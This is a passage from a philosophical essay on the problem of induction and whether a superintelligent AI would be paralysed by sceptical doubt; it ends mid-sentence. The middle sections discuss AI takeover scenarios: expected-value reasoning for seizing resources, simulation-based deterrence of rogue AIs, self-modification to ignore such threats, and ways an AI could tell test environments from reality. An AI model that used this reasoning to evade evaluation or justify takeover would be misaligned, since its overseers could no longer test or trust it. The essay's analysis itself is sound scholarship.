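P. F. Strawson argued in 1952 that the sceptic misunderstands the word "reasonable". Suppose a woman believes that a certain berry is poisonous because she has known many people eat it, young and old, in different places and seasons, and all of them fell ill. We would accept that as a good reason. According to Strawson, having plentiful and varied evidence is what we mean by having a good reason for a belief of this kind. Asking whether it is reasonable to rely on such evidence in general is like asking whether a country's whole legal system is legal. We consult the law to judge whether a particular act is legal, and there is no further law to consult about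 the system as a whole.

The usual objection is that a definition cannot guarantee a result. If the people of some island used "reasonable" to mean "in accordance with the oracle", they could truly call their weather forecasts reasonable, but the forecasts could still be wrong and their boats could sink. Laurence BonJour wanted a reason to think that inductive conclusions are likely to be true. Strawson himself agreed that whether induction will keep succeeding is a separate, factual question, and this is presumably the question that worries Hume's readers.

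Strawson's reply works better against the charge of hypocrisy than against Hume. The critic accuses the forecaster of breaking a rule of good reasoning, but by ordinary standards people can support a forecast with enough varied evidence, without first solving Hume's problem. A critic who requires a solution is proposing a new standard, so he cannot complain that the forecaster has fallen short of the existing one. A better objection would be that evidence about superintelligent machines is neither plentiful nor varied.

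### Carrying on as the best bet

Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, accepted Hume's argument completely, but he argued in 1938 that we can have a reason to use induction without having any reason to think it will succeed. Similarly, a doctor who does not know whether an operation will save her patient has a reason to operate if nothing else could save him. Philosophers call Reichenbach's argument a vindication of induction, to distinguish it from an argument that inductive conclusions are probably true.

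Reichenbach's argument concerns frequencies. Suppose *m* of the first *n* parts from a factory are faulty, so that the observed frequency f(n) is m/n. His "straight rule" is to estimate that the long-run frequency will equal the one observed so far, and to revise the estimate as more parts arrive. The frequency has a limit p if it eventually comes as close to p as anyone likes and stays there:

for every ε > 0 there is an N such that |f(n) − p| < ε for all n ≥ N

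The frequency either has a limit or does not, and a person uses either the straight rule or something else, which gives four cases.

| | The frequency has a limit | The frequency has no limit |
|---|---|---|
| Use the straight rule | The estimates approach the limit | There is no limit to find |
| Use another method | The estimates may or may not approach the limit | There is no limit to find |

Someone who uses the straight rule must approach the limit if it exists, because her estimates are the frequencies that approach it. If no limit exists, no method can find it. Shaffer (2017), in *Grounding Reichenbach's Pragmatic Vindication of Induction*, restates the argument with two principles from decision theory, minimax and dominance. Minimax recommends the option whose worst result is least bad. Dominance recommends an option that is never worse than its rival and sometimes better.

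Infinitely many other rules also approach the limit. One such rule adds 50/n to the frequency observed in n parts, up to a maximum of 1. If 20 of the first 100 parts are faulty, the straight rule gives 0.2 and this one gives 0.7. After a million parts the two differ by only 0.00005, so if one converges on the limit, the other does too. Someone could construct such a rule to give any estimate she liked today. Reichenbach replied that the straight rule is simpler to use and carries the smallest risk.

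Salmon, in *On Vindicating Induction*, tried to exclude the rivals to the straight rule by arguing that they lead to contradictions. For example, if we add 50/n to the frequency of faulty parts and also to the frequency of sound ones, the two estimates add up to more than 1. But he also had to restrict the predicates that the rule may use, and he discussed Goodman's "grue" in this connection. Formal learning theorists such as Kevin Kelly instead add further goals, like reaching the truth quickly and with as few changes of mind as possible. They argue that only a method that prefers simpler hypotheses meets these goals, though their results assume a particular list of hypotheses and of ways the data could turn out.

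The definition of a limit guarantees that some N exists but not that it is small, so the straight rule's first million estimates may all be far off. Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, considers it a more damaging objection that some sequences without a limit are easy to predict. In a pattern like one Schurz describes, a lamp is on for one minute, off for two, on for four, off for eight, and so on. The share of minutes it has been on swings forever between one third and about two thirds, yet anyone who notices the pattern can predict every minute. The right-hand column of the table is therefore correct only if success means finding a limit, but most people who make forecasts want to know what will happen next.

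A bet can also do harm. Reichenbach compared someone who uses induction to a fisherman in unknown waters, who may as well cast his net. Marc Lange pointed out that this assumes casting the net does no harm. A forecast that a superintelligent machine will freeze could do great harm if people became less careful because of it.

Reichenbach saw that a clairvoyant might beat the straight rule. He answered that someone who uses induction could notice the clairvoyant's success and infer that it would continue. Schurz built a theory on this remark. He distinguishes ordinary induction, or object-induction, which infers future events from past ones, from meta-induction, which uses the track records of prediction methods to decide which methods to follow. The meta-inductivist combines the forecasts of every method whose current forecast and past results are accessible to her, whether it belongs to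 a statistician or a fortune-teller.

A meta-inductivist can end up following a method other than ordinary induction. Suppose a light alternates between off and on, starting with off. Someone who always predicts whichever state has been more common so far, and "on" when there is a tie, will be wrong every time, while someone who always predicts the opposite will be right. The meta-inductivist will come to follow the second person.

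The meta-inductivist can't just copy whichever method has done best so far. In one of Schurz's computer simulations, four methods predicted wrongly whenever a cautious imitator copied them, so the imitator's success rate fell towards zero although theirs averaged 3/4. Investors can face the same problem when so many follow a successful tip that the share price collapses. The meta-inductivist protects herself by averaging all the forecasts, giving more weight to methods that have done better. With two methods and 100 rounds, Schurz's formula gives a method that has scored 90 points more than a thousand times the weight of one that has scored 60.

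Schurz can then use a theorem from machine learning. Suppose each forecast earns a score between 0 and 1, under a scoring rule that never gives an average of two forecasts less than the average of their scores. After n rounds with m methods:

her success rate ≥ the best method's success rate − 1.78 × √(ln m / n)

The term after the minus sign limits her regret, which is how far her average score falls behind the best method's. With ten methods and a thousand rounds, the limit is 1.78 × √(2.303/1000), or about 0.085. So if the best method averages 0.90, she averages at least about 0.815. With a hundred times as many rounds, the limit would be about 0.0085. The theorem holds for every possible sequence of events, even one that a demon has chosen to mislead her, so it does not assume that nature is uniform.

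Some scoring rules allow a tighter limit. The logarithmic rule penalises a forecaster according to how improbable she thought the actual result was, and for this rule Sterkenburg derives a limit of (ln m)/n, or 0.0023 in the same case. (Schurz's article gives this smaller figure for the first limit too, apparently by leaving out the square root and the constant.) *Solomonoff induction* (2026) extends the idea to a predictor that combines every computable method, though no computer could run this predictor exactly. On any sequence, its total penalty exceeds that of any one of those methods by at most a constant.

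Doing almost as well as the best method is little comfort if every method does badly. The theorem also supports induction only about methods (meta-induction), so Schurz needs a further argument to support induction about bread or machines (object-induction). He observes that object-induction has so far predicted much better than its rivals, and concludes that a meta-inductivist is justified in continuing to favour it. Sterkenburg thinks this can justify following scientific induction only "for now", since the weights would shift if another method began to do better. He adds that science has to be very far ahead, because otherwise many weak rivals could together outweigh it.

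Leah Henderson objected that Schurz's further argument relies on an untenable assumption about how closely the two strategies approximate each other. Schurz replied in *Henderson on Meta-Induction and the Problem of Induction* (2023) that a much weaker assumption is enough. But agreement may never be enough, since a stopped clock agrees with a working one twice a day and we still have no reason to consult it.

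The meta-inductivist also needs induction to trust the track records, just as the company with the bookkeeping assistant needed it to trust its logs. Schurz assumes that people make their forecasts with ordinary predicates such as "green", and so sets Goodman's problem aside. Finally, the guarantee is useful only after repeated forecasts. With ten methods, the limit on regret is greater than 1 for the first seven rounds, so the theorem guarantees nothing about those forecasts, and nobody has yet scored one forecast about a superintelligent machine.

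Worley also treats the choice of assumptions as a bet, recommending those least likely to make researchers trust an unsafe design. In his 2018 paper he calls such assumptions "hinge propositions", a term he borrows from Wittgenstein. In the first of his two examples, designers could build an AI to assume that there are moral facts, to assume that there are none, or to leave the question open. If there are none, an AI that looked for them might settle on an arbitrary rule and impose it on people who wanted something else. Worley therefore recommends leaving the question open.

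Worley's other example shows how much the method depends on ordinary evidence. He recommends assuming that an AI has a mind, because he expects techniques that work on its program and behaviour to fail. The opposite assumption looks safer to him, since those techniques do not depend on whether the AI has a mind. In 2018 he based his expectation on the failure of early AI systems with hand-written rules and on Goodhart's curse, the tendency of a measure to drift away from its target when people optimise for it. His 2019 revision keeps only the second reason.

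Both reasons are predictions from experience. Researchers could avoid ever trusting an unsafe design by assuming that every design is unsafe, but to choose among designs they need such predictions.

### An engineer's forecast

Suppose an engineer has tested a new warehouse robot on 2,000 runs, and it dropped its load six times. A customer wants to know how often it will fail next year. The straight rule gives 6/2,000, or 0.3%, which would mean 300 failures in 100,000 runs.

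On Hume's account, she can report that she expects about 300 failures and describe the tests that led her to expect them, without claiming to have answered the sceptic. A Pyrrhonist would say only that this is how things appear. If she has also gone through the logs and tried hard to make the robot fail, she can call the estimate well tested in Carneades's sense. On Peirce's view, she can ignore a customer who asks whether the past is any guide to the future, but not one who points out that she ran every test on a dry floor and that his loading bay is wet.

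For Quine and Yudkowsky, she can defend or correct the figure using anything she knows, including the physics of wheels on wet concrete and the record of her earlier forecasts. If she predicted 0.3% for each of the last five models and they all failed at 1%, she should change her method. On Wittgenstein's account, she does not have to prove that the world existed when she ran the tests, because that is a hinge, but the resemblance between the test hall and the loading bay is not. By Strawson's standard, her forecast is reasonable if her tests were varied as well as numerous, and less reasonable if she tested only on dry floors.

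Following Reichenbach, she would offer 0.3% as a wager. She could promise that her estimate will approach the robot's long-run failure rate, if it has one, as she keeps counting, but not that it will be close by next year. The rule that adds 50/n gives 2.8%, or 2,800 failures, and she could make the same promise about this rule's estimates. Under Schurz's method, she would combine several forecasting methods, weighting each by how well it did on earlier robots. With four methods and records of fifty robots, her average score could still be about 0.30 worse than that of the best method. That guarantee is too loose to be much use to a customer who wants to know whether the failure rate is 0.3% or 2.8%.

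Under Worley's rule, she should ask which mistake is worse. If a falling load could kill someone, she should tell the customer to keep people away from the robot on wet floors until she has tested it there. This advice would be a precaution, and she would still have no failure rate to give him for the wet loading bay.

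## Giving sceptical scenarios a probability

Although the engineer cannot prove that her tests are any guide to next year, she could also give a low credence to the possibility that they are no guide at all, and work out how much this changes her forecast. Someone who predicts that a superintelligent machine may freeze could do the same. He would still have no answer to the sceptic, but nobody could accuse him of ignoring the question.

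### A credence of about 1%

In *1% Skepticism*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2015) says he is about 99% confident that the world is roughly as he takes it to be. He spreads the other 1% over all radically sceptical scenarios, including one in which induction fails completely and the future is nothing like the past. He would accept any figure from 0.1% to 1% for that remainder, give or take a factor of ten.

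He arrives at it by considering particular doubts. For instance, he thinks dreams are sketchier than waking experience, so his detailed view of his office suggests that he is awake. But researchers disagree about what dreams are like. He gives a 20% chance that he is wrong about dreams in general and, if he is, a 20% chance that he often dreams of ordinary hours at his desk. That makes a 4% chance that he often has experiences like his present one while asleep. Given that, he cannot see how his credence that he is dreaming now could be as low as 0.001%, and he settles on about 0.1%.

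He gives similar probabilities to being a Boltzmann brain or some other cosmic accident, and to living in a simulation so small or short-lived that most of his beliefs are false. (A large, stable simulation does not count, for the reason Chalmers gives.) But he sees no reason to give even 0.0001% to the hypothesis that aliens put his brain in a vat last night, because nothing else he believes supports it.

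If correct, these doubts would undermine the evidence for them. Schwitzgebel replies that someone who sees the world only through video feeds should trust them less if they contain evidence that they are faulty. He thinks only a high credence in one particular scenario is unstable, and a 1% credence that all one's records are worthless is consistent with 99% confidence in them.

Schwitzgebel found that sceptical arguments made a small practical difference to him, though some philosophers say they make none to anyone. Walking across an empty campus after reading about dreams, he thought there was perhaps a 0.3% chance that he was dreaming, so he spread his arms and tried to fly. He counted flying in a dream as a gain of 100 and a failed attempt in waking life as a loss of 0.1. Even if he could fly in only half of such dreams, trying had an expected value of about +0.05, compared with −0.003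 for walking on.

On another day he could not decide whether to weed the garden or read Borges. He valued reading at 2 units now and 1 later, and weeding at −1 now and 4 later, so each was worth 3. Then he gave a 1% credence to scenarios in which the future had only an even chance of arriving as planned. This reduced the value of reading to 2.995 and of weeding to 2.980, so he chose to read.

A machine that treated scepticism this way would still act, though a little differently from one that ignored it, perhaps by preferring quick results.

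### The forecaster's calculation

Suppose the forecaster has a credence of 0.99 that the world is ordinary, and thinks that in an ordinary world there is a 0.3 chance that a superintelligent machine would freeze. He has no idea what would happen if some sceptical scenario were true, so he calls the chance of paralysis in that case *x*. Then:

P(freezes) = 0.99 × 0.3 + 0.01 × *x* = 0.297 + 0.01*x*

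Since *x* is a probability between 0 and 1, the total lies between 0.297 and 0.307. No forecaster can estimate the behaviour of an unbuilt machine to within one percentage point, so he doesn't need to estimate *x*. Ordinary objections can change the total far more. If a critic persuades him that developers would probably notice and repair a frozen machine, and he lowers 0.3 to 0.2, the total falls to between 0.198 and 0.208.

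The width of the range always equals his credence in the sceptical scenarios. With a credence of 0.5 in them, the total could be anything from 0.15 to 0.65, and with 0.99 it could be anything from 0.003 to 0.993. The calculation is therefore reassuring only if he is justified in giving the scenarios a credence of 1%.

A follower of Hume will also object that assigning a credence to sceptical scenarios doesn't answer an argument about justification. If Hume's dilemma leaves our expectations unjustified, then the 0.99 and the 0.3 are unjustified too. The forecaster has stated precisely how confident he is but has not yet given any reason to be that confident.

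### Where the low figure comes from

He might hope that experience supplies the reason. Let O be the hypothesis that the world is ordinary, S a sceptical hypothesis, and E everything he has experienced. Bayes's theorem says how E changes the odds between them:

P(O | E) / P(S | E) = [P(E | O) / P(E | S)] × [P(O) / P(S)]

The first fraction on the right compares how strongly the two hypotheses predict his experience. If they predict it equally well, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Someone who starts at 99 to 1 in favour of an ordinary world, or at even odds, will still have the same odds after a lifetime of such experience. The odds between "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue" also stay the same until the date in the definition of "grue".

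If the hypotheses predict the same experiences, the low figure comes entirely from the prior probability he gave the sceptical hypothesis. The sceptic disputes that prior and can ask why it should be 0.01 and not 0.5, and no observation will settle the matter.

Huemer thinks reflection can settle the question in the case of the brain in a vat. He starts with a broad version of the hypothesis, which says only that scientists are stimulating a brain somehow. This version predicts our experience poorly. To illustrate this, he had a computer make 200 pictures by filling a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels with random colours, and all of them looked like static. Nearly all the sequences of experience a brain could have would be just as meaningless, so if we treat every sequence as equally likely, coherent experience is almost impossible on the broad hypothesis.

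The sceptic can answer that scientists would not choose experiences at random. Huemer replies that they might be trying to produce pleasure, comedy or the sensation of purple, and that few of their possible aims would lead them to simulate an uneventful life in the early twenty-first century. The scientists would also need equipment that never visibly failed and a gigantic program in which nobody ever noticed a bug.

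To get round this, the sceptic can write the details into the hypothesis, so that the scientists are perfect programmers who want to simulate an uneventful life. This narrow version predicts our experience, but it pays for the improvement with a lower prior:

P(vat and coherent experience) = P(vat) × P(coherent experience | vat)

If only one vat in a thousand would produce coherent experience (an illustrative figure, since Huemer declines to estimate it), the narrow hypothesis starts out a thousand times less probable than the broad one. Narrowing the real-world hypothesis in the same way lowers its probability much less, because we would expect people with working senses in a world of lasting objects to have coherent experience anyway.

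The argument depends on the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. The principle can give conflicting answers. For example, if we know only that a 100-mile journey took between one and two hours, treating all durations as equally likely gives a 1/2 chance that it took less than an hour and a half. Treating all speeds from 50 to 100 miles an hour as equally likely gives 2/3. Huemer prefers 2/3 because the speed explains the duration, not the other way round. He admits that he has no complete rule for such choices, but says that both natural ways of dividing up the vat scenarios favour the real world, so the burden is on the sceptic to produce a division that does not.

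A sceptic might refuse to assign priors at all. Huemer replies that the sceptic then cannot say that our beliefs are improbable. It would follow only that we cannot tell how well justified they are, which is a weaker conclusion than the sceptic wanted.

This is a good case against the vat hypothesis, but it doesn't help the forecaster with induction. To keep the comparison fair, Huemer lets both hypotheses assume a world of lasting objects that obey consistent laws, since a vat and a computer need such a world as much as a table does. Hume's question is why we should expect the laws to stay consistent. Huemer criticises theories that could accommodate any pattern, such as the theory that God pushes the planets along their orbits and might do something else next year. But "the orbits will change next year" deserves a low prior only if we may treat the regular pattern as the natural one, and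 Goodman's grue puzzle is how to justify that.

The case is also weaker for an AI system than for a person. Huemer finds it hard to see why anyone would simulate an ordinary life, but developers have a good reason to simulate ordinary office work for an AI, because they want to know how it will behave when doing such work. An AI that is sorting invoices therefore can't treat how routine the task is as strong evidence that the invoices are real.

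### Neo's mistake

A low prior can also be inadequate for someone who has already learned that her experience is deceptive. *Why Neo was too confident that he had escaped the Matrix* (Elga 2003) discusses the hero of the 1999 film *The Matrix*. After Neo wakes up in a pod, rebels tell him that machines had kept him in a simulation all his life. He believes them, and he also believes that he is now out of it.

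Elga agrees that Neo should conclude that something strange is going on, but doesn't think he should be confident about what it is. Neo's life as a programmer may have been real, and the pill may have put him into a simulation of being a rebel. Or he may have been in simulations throughout, first an inner one and then an outer one. Both stories fit what he sees on the hovercraft as well as the rebels' story does, so seeing it doesn't change the odds among the three.

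The one piece of evidence that does distinguish the two hypotheses is Neo's discovery that he is "The One", a saviour with special powers. If he had really escaped, this would be an extraordinary coincidence, because very few of the people in the pods could be the saviour. If someone had built a simulation for him to enjoy, they would be quite likely to give him the leading role. If the chance of his being The One is one in a million given a real escape and one in ten given a simulation, the discovery multiplies the odds in favour of a simulation by 100,000.

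Elga begins his handout by saying that it is obviously reasonable for the rest of us to be confident that we are not in such a scenario, and lists several theories of why. He leaves the reader to work out what they imply for Neo. If sceptical hypotheses are inherently implausible, that helps Neo less than it helps us, because he now has strong evidence that one of them is true and must choose among them. An AI system that had discovered that several of its tasks were tests would be in a similar position when someone told it the next one was real.

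### Deciding when the world may not be real

Unlike a forecaster, who only has to say how likely a scenario is, an agent has to choose how to act. One argument makes that choice look easy. In the discussion thread *Rolf Nelson How to deter a rogue AI*, a commenter imagines the reasoning of a paperclip maximiser, an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI reasons that if its world is real, it can make more paperclips by taking over. If its world is a simulation, nothing it does will change the number of real paperclips. So it should act as if the world were real.

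In general, let *p* be the agent's credence in an ordinary world and *g* what it gains there by acting. If its choice makes no difference in the sceptical case, the advantage of acting is

*p* × *g* + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p* × *g*

This is greater than zero whenever *p* and *g* are. An agent that was 99.9% sure it was being deceived would still have a reason to act, just as a prisoner who thinks her cell door is almost certainly locked may as well try the handle. Corabi's machine could then act despite its doubts without answering the sceptic or relying on any human quirk. It would need only some credence that acting works and some estimate of what acting would achieve if it did.

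The argument fails if the choice makes a difference in the sceptical case. For example, an AI might have a credence of 0.99 that it is in the ordinary world, where it would gain 10 by seizing some resource. It might have a credence of 0.01 that it is in a simulated test, whose designers will reward it with 2,000 if it leaves the resource alone.

| | Ordinary world (0.99) | Simulated test (0.01) | Expected gain |
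|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 10 | 0 | 9.9 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 2,000 | 20 |

Doing nothing has the higher expected value, 20 against 9.9, even though the AI is almost certain that the test is not happening. At these credences, doing nothing is better only if the reward is more than 99 times the ordinary gain. With a reward of 900, acting would be better, with an expected value of 9.9 against 9.

This makes absurd possibilities count too, because one can always imagine a bigger reward. Schwitzgebel imagines a being who will give him 10⁵⁰ lifetimes of pleasure if he weeds the garden. He gives three reasons for ignoring this possibility. First, for every such being, he can imagine another who rewards the opposite. Second, a reward that lasts 10²⁰ times as long may not be 10²⁰ times as good. Third, it would be reasonable for him to refuse an almost certain loss in exchange for a tiny chance of an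 enormous gain.

The first of these reasons can overturn the result in the table. If the AI thinks half of the possible tests reward doing nothing and half reward acting, each option gets 0.005 × 2,000 = 10 from the tests, and acting wins by 19.9 to 10. Doing nothing wins only if the AI thinks the tests that reward it are roughly three or more times as likely as the tests that reward acting. So the AI needs some evidence about what the designers want, as well as a suspicion that the designers exist.

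The stakes can also be higher if the sceptical scenario is false. An AI that may be able to colonise the universe if its world is real, but can gain only a few planets if it is not, might reasonably act as though its world were real even if it thought this unlikely. The essay *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* describes an imaginary AI that outsiders manipulate with claims about simulations. It attributes the AI's gullibility mainly to the fact that the AI considered only which hypothesis was more probable and not what was at stake under each.

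### Would an AI hold back because it might be in a simulation?

In 2007 Rolf Nelson suggested that people could use such reasoning to protect themselves from a rogue AI that they had no other power over. He developed the idea in a series of blog posts, including *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007). People would promise that if they built a friendly AI, they would have it simulate the rogue AIs that might have existed instead. Each simulated rogue would see what the real one would have seen. If it spared humanity, its simulators would let it achieve its goal. If not, they would switch it off. A real rogue that knew about the promise could not be sure whether it was real or simulated.

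Nelson valued a complete takeover at 1 and a takeover that left people reasonably free at 0.999, since humanity would take up very little of what the AI wanted. Let *q* be the AI's credence that it is in the simulation. Sparing people is worth 0.999 either way. Harming them is worth 1 if the world is real and 0 if it is simulated, so its expected value is 1 − *q*. The AI therefore does better by sparing people whenever *q* is above 0.001, which is about the credence Schwitzgebel gives to sceptical simulations.

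Nelson accepted that no human being would give in to such an argument, and asked whether an AI might. He noted that in 2004 Elga had described a similar threat against a human villain, Dr. Evil. Elga concluded that Dr. Evil ought to let it deter him, but was "not entirely comfortable" with the conclusion. Nelson also listed ways the plan could fail. The AI might destroy the world before it thought about simulations, its designers might have built in the assumption that its world is real, or its goals might refer only to things outside any simulation. He thought the plan had a small chance of success but was worth pursuing, given what was at stake.

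One commenter in the LessWrong thread pointed out that a rogue AI could alter itself so that it no longer understood such threats. Another worked out when the AI should do this, assuming that the simulators punish an AI that has done so. It should alter itself only if *a* × *r* is greater than *b*, where *a* is its chance of achieving its goal if it destroys humanity, *b* is its chance if it doesn't, and *r* is its credence that it is in the real world. With *a* at 0.99 and *b* at 0.95, it would have to be more than about 96% sure that its world was real.

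Nelson's plan also seems useless against the paperclip maximiser, which does not care about simulated paperclips. *You can in fact bamboozle an unaligned AI* (Matolcsi, 2024) avoids this problem by offering a reward outside the simulation. If humanity builds an AI that shares its values and goes on to settle much of the universe, it should run many simulations of civilisations like ours at the moment when an AI takes over. Any AI that leaves the people on its simulated Earth alive and free will receive ten planets in the real universe. An AI that spares us therefore gives up one planet if its world is real and gains ten if it is simulated. On average, it gains by sparing us if its credence that it is in the simulation is above 1/11, or about 9%.

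According to Matolcsi, before the AI becomes intelligent enough to find out whether it is in a simulation, it must commit itself never to harm people. It should also stop anyone from building another dangerous AI. These limits restrict the AI much less than the paralysis Corabi has in mind, because it can still conquer the rest of the universe. Matolcsi adds that an AI in a hurry might still kill a great many people during the takeover.

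Nate Soares, who has written about AI risk with Yudkowsky, doubts that the survivors would have enough resources to keep the bargain. If humanity's success depended on 75 coincidences, each with even odds, it would happen in about one case in 4 × 10²², and the few successful civilisations could hardly secure a single star for all the others. Matolcsi thinks the odds are much better than that. The researcher Wei Dai objected in the comments that nobody alive today can bind people in the distant future, who may not want to give up planets to keep their ancestors' promise. Someone else suggested that a victorious AI could run its own simulations, so that its younger self would expect to be in one that rewarded ruthlessness.

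Soares had already argued, in *Distinguishing test from training*, that an AI could tell the real world from its developers' test environments. The real world would be the first environment large enough to explain where the AI and its makers came from, and the first with much more computing power than the AI itself uses. To keep the AI in doubt, its developers would have to interfere with its thinking every time it checked. The AI could make this harder by factoring an enormous number and using the factors throughout its later reasoning, so that a faked answer would cause errors everywhere.

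Yudkowsky and Soares repeated the argument in 2025 in *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They add that if an AI made brilliant trades on the stock market, its developers could not plausibly fake the billion human trades it would see in response. This is a strong objection to deceiving a superintelligent AI with today's technology, but a weaker one to Matolcsi, whose simulators are far more advanced than the AI and may live in a universe with different physics. The AI would have to judge how large a real universe ought to look without knowing whether it had ever seen one.

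Yudkowsky and Soares use the argument from symmetry against simulators of that kind. They see no particular reason why beings beyond the visible universe would care what an AI does to us. Some might punish it for killing people, but others might be upset if it did not. Meanwhile, the Earth's resources would be very useful to it in the first stage of its expansion.

Matolcsi does have a reason to expect an imbalance. The descendants of a civilisation like ours are the people most likely to simulate a crisis like ours, and they would probably favour human beings. He published his plan partly so that a future AI would read it and take it as evidence. Alexey Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* likewise addresses the AI directly and tells it that it is probably in a simulation that tests its benevolence. But a promise is easy to write, and an AI could see that frightened people would make one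 whether or not anyone would keep it.

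## Whether a reply that serves us would also serve the machine

An AI that weighed up such a promise would already be acting without an answer to the sceptic, much as people do. If people are right to act this way, a superintelligent machine could presumably do so for the same reason, and Corabi would have no grounds for expecting it to stop acting. If people are wrong to do so, then forecasters are also wrong to rely on experience to predict what the machine will do.

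### The dilemma

A critic can set this out as an argument:

1. Either it is rational to rely on induction without first answering the sceptic, or it is not.
2. If it is rational, a superintelligent machine would recognise this and carry on, so the forecast is false.
3. If it is not rational, the forecaster has no rational support for the forecast, because he used induction to make it.
4. So the forecast is either false or unsupported.

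According to the charge of hypocrisy, the forecaster must answer the sceptic before he uses induction. Under the dilemma, he can reply that he needs no answer, but he must then explain why the machine would need one. The better he defends himself against the charge, therefore, the weaker his forecast seems. If he follows Strawson and says that relying on varied evidence is simply what "reasonable" means, the same definition applies to the machine. Reichenbach's bet on induction is open to any agent that wants to know what will happen next. Only Hume's appeal to human nature excludes the machine, and a critic will say that it makes the forecast a product of human nature too.

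Step 2, however, assumes that the machine would notice what is rational and act on it, and that rationality requires carrying on rather than merely permitting it. Step 3 assumes that a habit can justify a belief only if someone can defend the habit.

### Relying on a method without proving it reliable

Externalists in the theory of knowledge hold that whether a belief is justified can depend on facts the believer could not discover by reflection. Some habits of judgment are good, such as Alston's habit of telling from a colleague's manner that the colleague is angry, without being able to say how he can tell.

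The best-known externalist theory is process reliabilism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) traces to a 1979 paper by Alvin Goldman. Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. Perception and memory qualify, while wishful thinking and guesswork do not. He left the required share of true beliefs vague, though it has to be well above half. For inferences, he added that the premises must be justified and the inference conditionally reliable, meaning that it usually leads from true premises to true conclusions.

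By this standard, the forecaster needs justified beliefs about people and computers, and a way of reasoning from them that tends to give true conclusions, but he doesn't need to prove that it does. His trust in experience can be a habit and still justify his forecast, so step 3 fails.

Externalism also weakens step 2. The machine's inductive inferences may be as reliable as ours, in which case its expectations are justified too. But it could not find this out by reflection alone, because a method's reliability depends on what the world is like. A machine that had to establish that its expectations were justified before continuing might stop even though they were justified, and this would give us no reason to distrust our own inferences.

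Externalism leaves paralysis possible but does not make it likely. To be paralysed, the machine would have to care about a question that most people never ask, and treat the lack of an answer as a reason to do nothing. It might instead read Goldman, conclude that its beliefs are justified if its methods are reliable, and continue working.

### What critics of externalism say

Laurence BonJour objected to reliabilism with the case of Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he or anyone else has it. One day the belief that the President is in New York comes into his head. Goldman's principle implies that the belief is justified, but BonJour thought it obvious that it isn't. A forecaster whose hunches about unbuilt machines happened to be accurate would be in Norman's position.

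Jack Lyons replied that a belief not inferred from other beliefs is justified only if it comes from a system that developed through learning and innate constraints. He assumes that Norman acquired his power suddenly, perhaps from radioactive waste or a neurosurgeon's prank. An AI system that learned to recognise faces during training might well meet Lyons's condition, but one whose developers added the ability overnight might not.

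The generality problem is more troublesome for the forecaster. When a man looks out of his window on a sunny afternoon and believes that there is a maple tree outside, he is using perception, but also vision, and more specifically vision of trees in good light. Each of these processes has its own success rate, and reliabilists have to say which one counts. The forecaster is using induction, which has a good record in ordinary cases such as expecting bread to nourish us, but he is also inferring the behaviour of an unbuilt mind from human psychology, and that kind of inference has no record.

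Lyons would classify the reasoning narrowly, by the exact mental procedure and the conditions that affect its accuracy, which counts against the forecaster. Erik Olsson would classify it as ordinary people do, since they tend to agree with one another. In an experiment by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues, at least 530 of 540 responses named an object with the same word of middling generality, the level of "dog" rather than "animal" or "labrador". It is hard to guess what word people would use at that level for a forecast about superintelligence.

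Goldman thinks we can often do without an exact classification. For example, Geraldine sinks more than 80% of her basketball shots, and her friend Henry can tell that she has a reliable technique even though he couldn't describe it. But Henry can tell because he has watched her shoot, and nobody has yet seen a series of forecasts about superintelligent machines come true. The forecaster may not need to prove that his method is reliable, but it still has to be reliable, and there is little evidence that it is.

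Other critics imagine a demon who deceives people by giving them experiences exactly like ours. Perception is unreliable in the demon's world, so reliabilism seems to imply that his victims' beliefs are unjustified, even though they have the same experiences as we do. Some reliabilists accept this and say that the victims are merely blameless. Others, including Peter Graham, judge a process by how well it works in normal conditions, which exclude such deception.

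It is less clear which conditions are normal for an AI system. If it has spent most of its existence in test environments that its developers invented, its beliefs about its customers may be unjustified by the same standard that justifies our beliefs. This difference between people and machines is real, but it would give the machine a reason to question its beliefs about those particular customers, not induction itself.

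Critics also complain that reliabilism allows Roxanne to confirm that her petrol gauge is reliable by reading it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this problem affects every theory that lets people trust a source before they have reason to think it reliable. James van Cleve argued that theories which forbid such trust lead to widespread scepticism. One proposal rules out only investigations that could never have gone against the hypothesis. Roxanne compared the gauge with itself, so it was bound to pass. A machine that compared its camera with its microphone could discover a mismatch, so it could check many of its sources properly without answering the sceptic.

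The objection that matters most to the dilemma concerns people who are given a reason to doubt what they believe. Alice sees a red vase in good light and believes that it is red. A friend then tells her that it is a white vase under red lamps. Her eyesight is as reliable as before, but she no longer seems justified in her belief. Goldman's explanation was roughly that a belief loses its justification if the person could have used another reliable process, such as listening to her friend, that would have led her to give it up. Later writers have found counterexamples, but the idea is plausible enough to apply to scepticism.

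Human philosophers who study sceptical arguments reach incompatible conclusions, so many of them must be wrong. Their reasoning on this subject is probably too unreliable to undermine the justification for our ordinary beliefs on Goldman's account. A superintelligent machine might reason about it far better. If its reasoning was reliable and led it to doubt experience, it would lose its justification for relying on experience, while we would keep ours because we lack such reasoning.

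The forecaster needs that difference between us and the machine, but he can't tell us about it. If he told us that a reliable reasoner would come to doubt experience, he would be in the position of Alice's friend, and we would lose our justification too.

### Two rational responses to the same evidence

Perhaps people are rational to carry on and the machine would be rational to stop. *Permissivism* (Smith 2023) surveys the debate about whether this is possible. Permissivists say that the same evidence can sometimes make it rational either to believe a claim or to suspend judgement about it. For example, after a long trial with complicated evidence, one juror might be convinced that the defendant is guilty while another remains undecided, and neither need be making a mistake. Impermissivists say that the evidence always allows only one rational response.

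If permissivism is true of induction, step 2 of the dilemma fails. The machine could see that carrying on is rational and still suspend judgement without error. Its hesitation would not show that the forecaster was wrong to go on trusting experience.

One argument for permissivism begins with William James's remark that we want to believe truths and also want to avoid believing falsehoods. The two aims conflict, because the safest way to avoid error is to believe very little. Thomas Kelly suggests that there is no single rational way to balance them. To make this exact, let a true belief be worth T, let a false one cost F, and let suspending judgement be worth nothing. Someone with credence *p* in a claim then does better to believe it when

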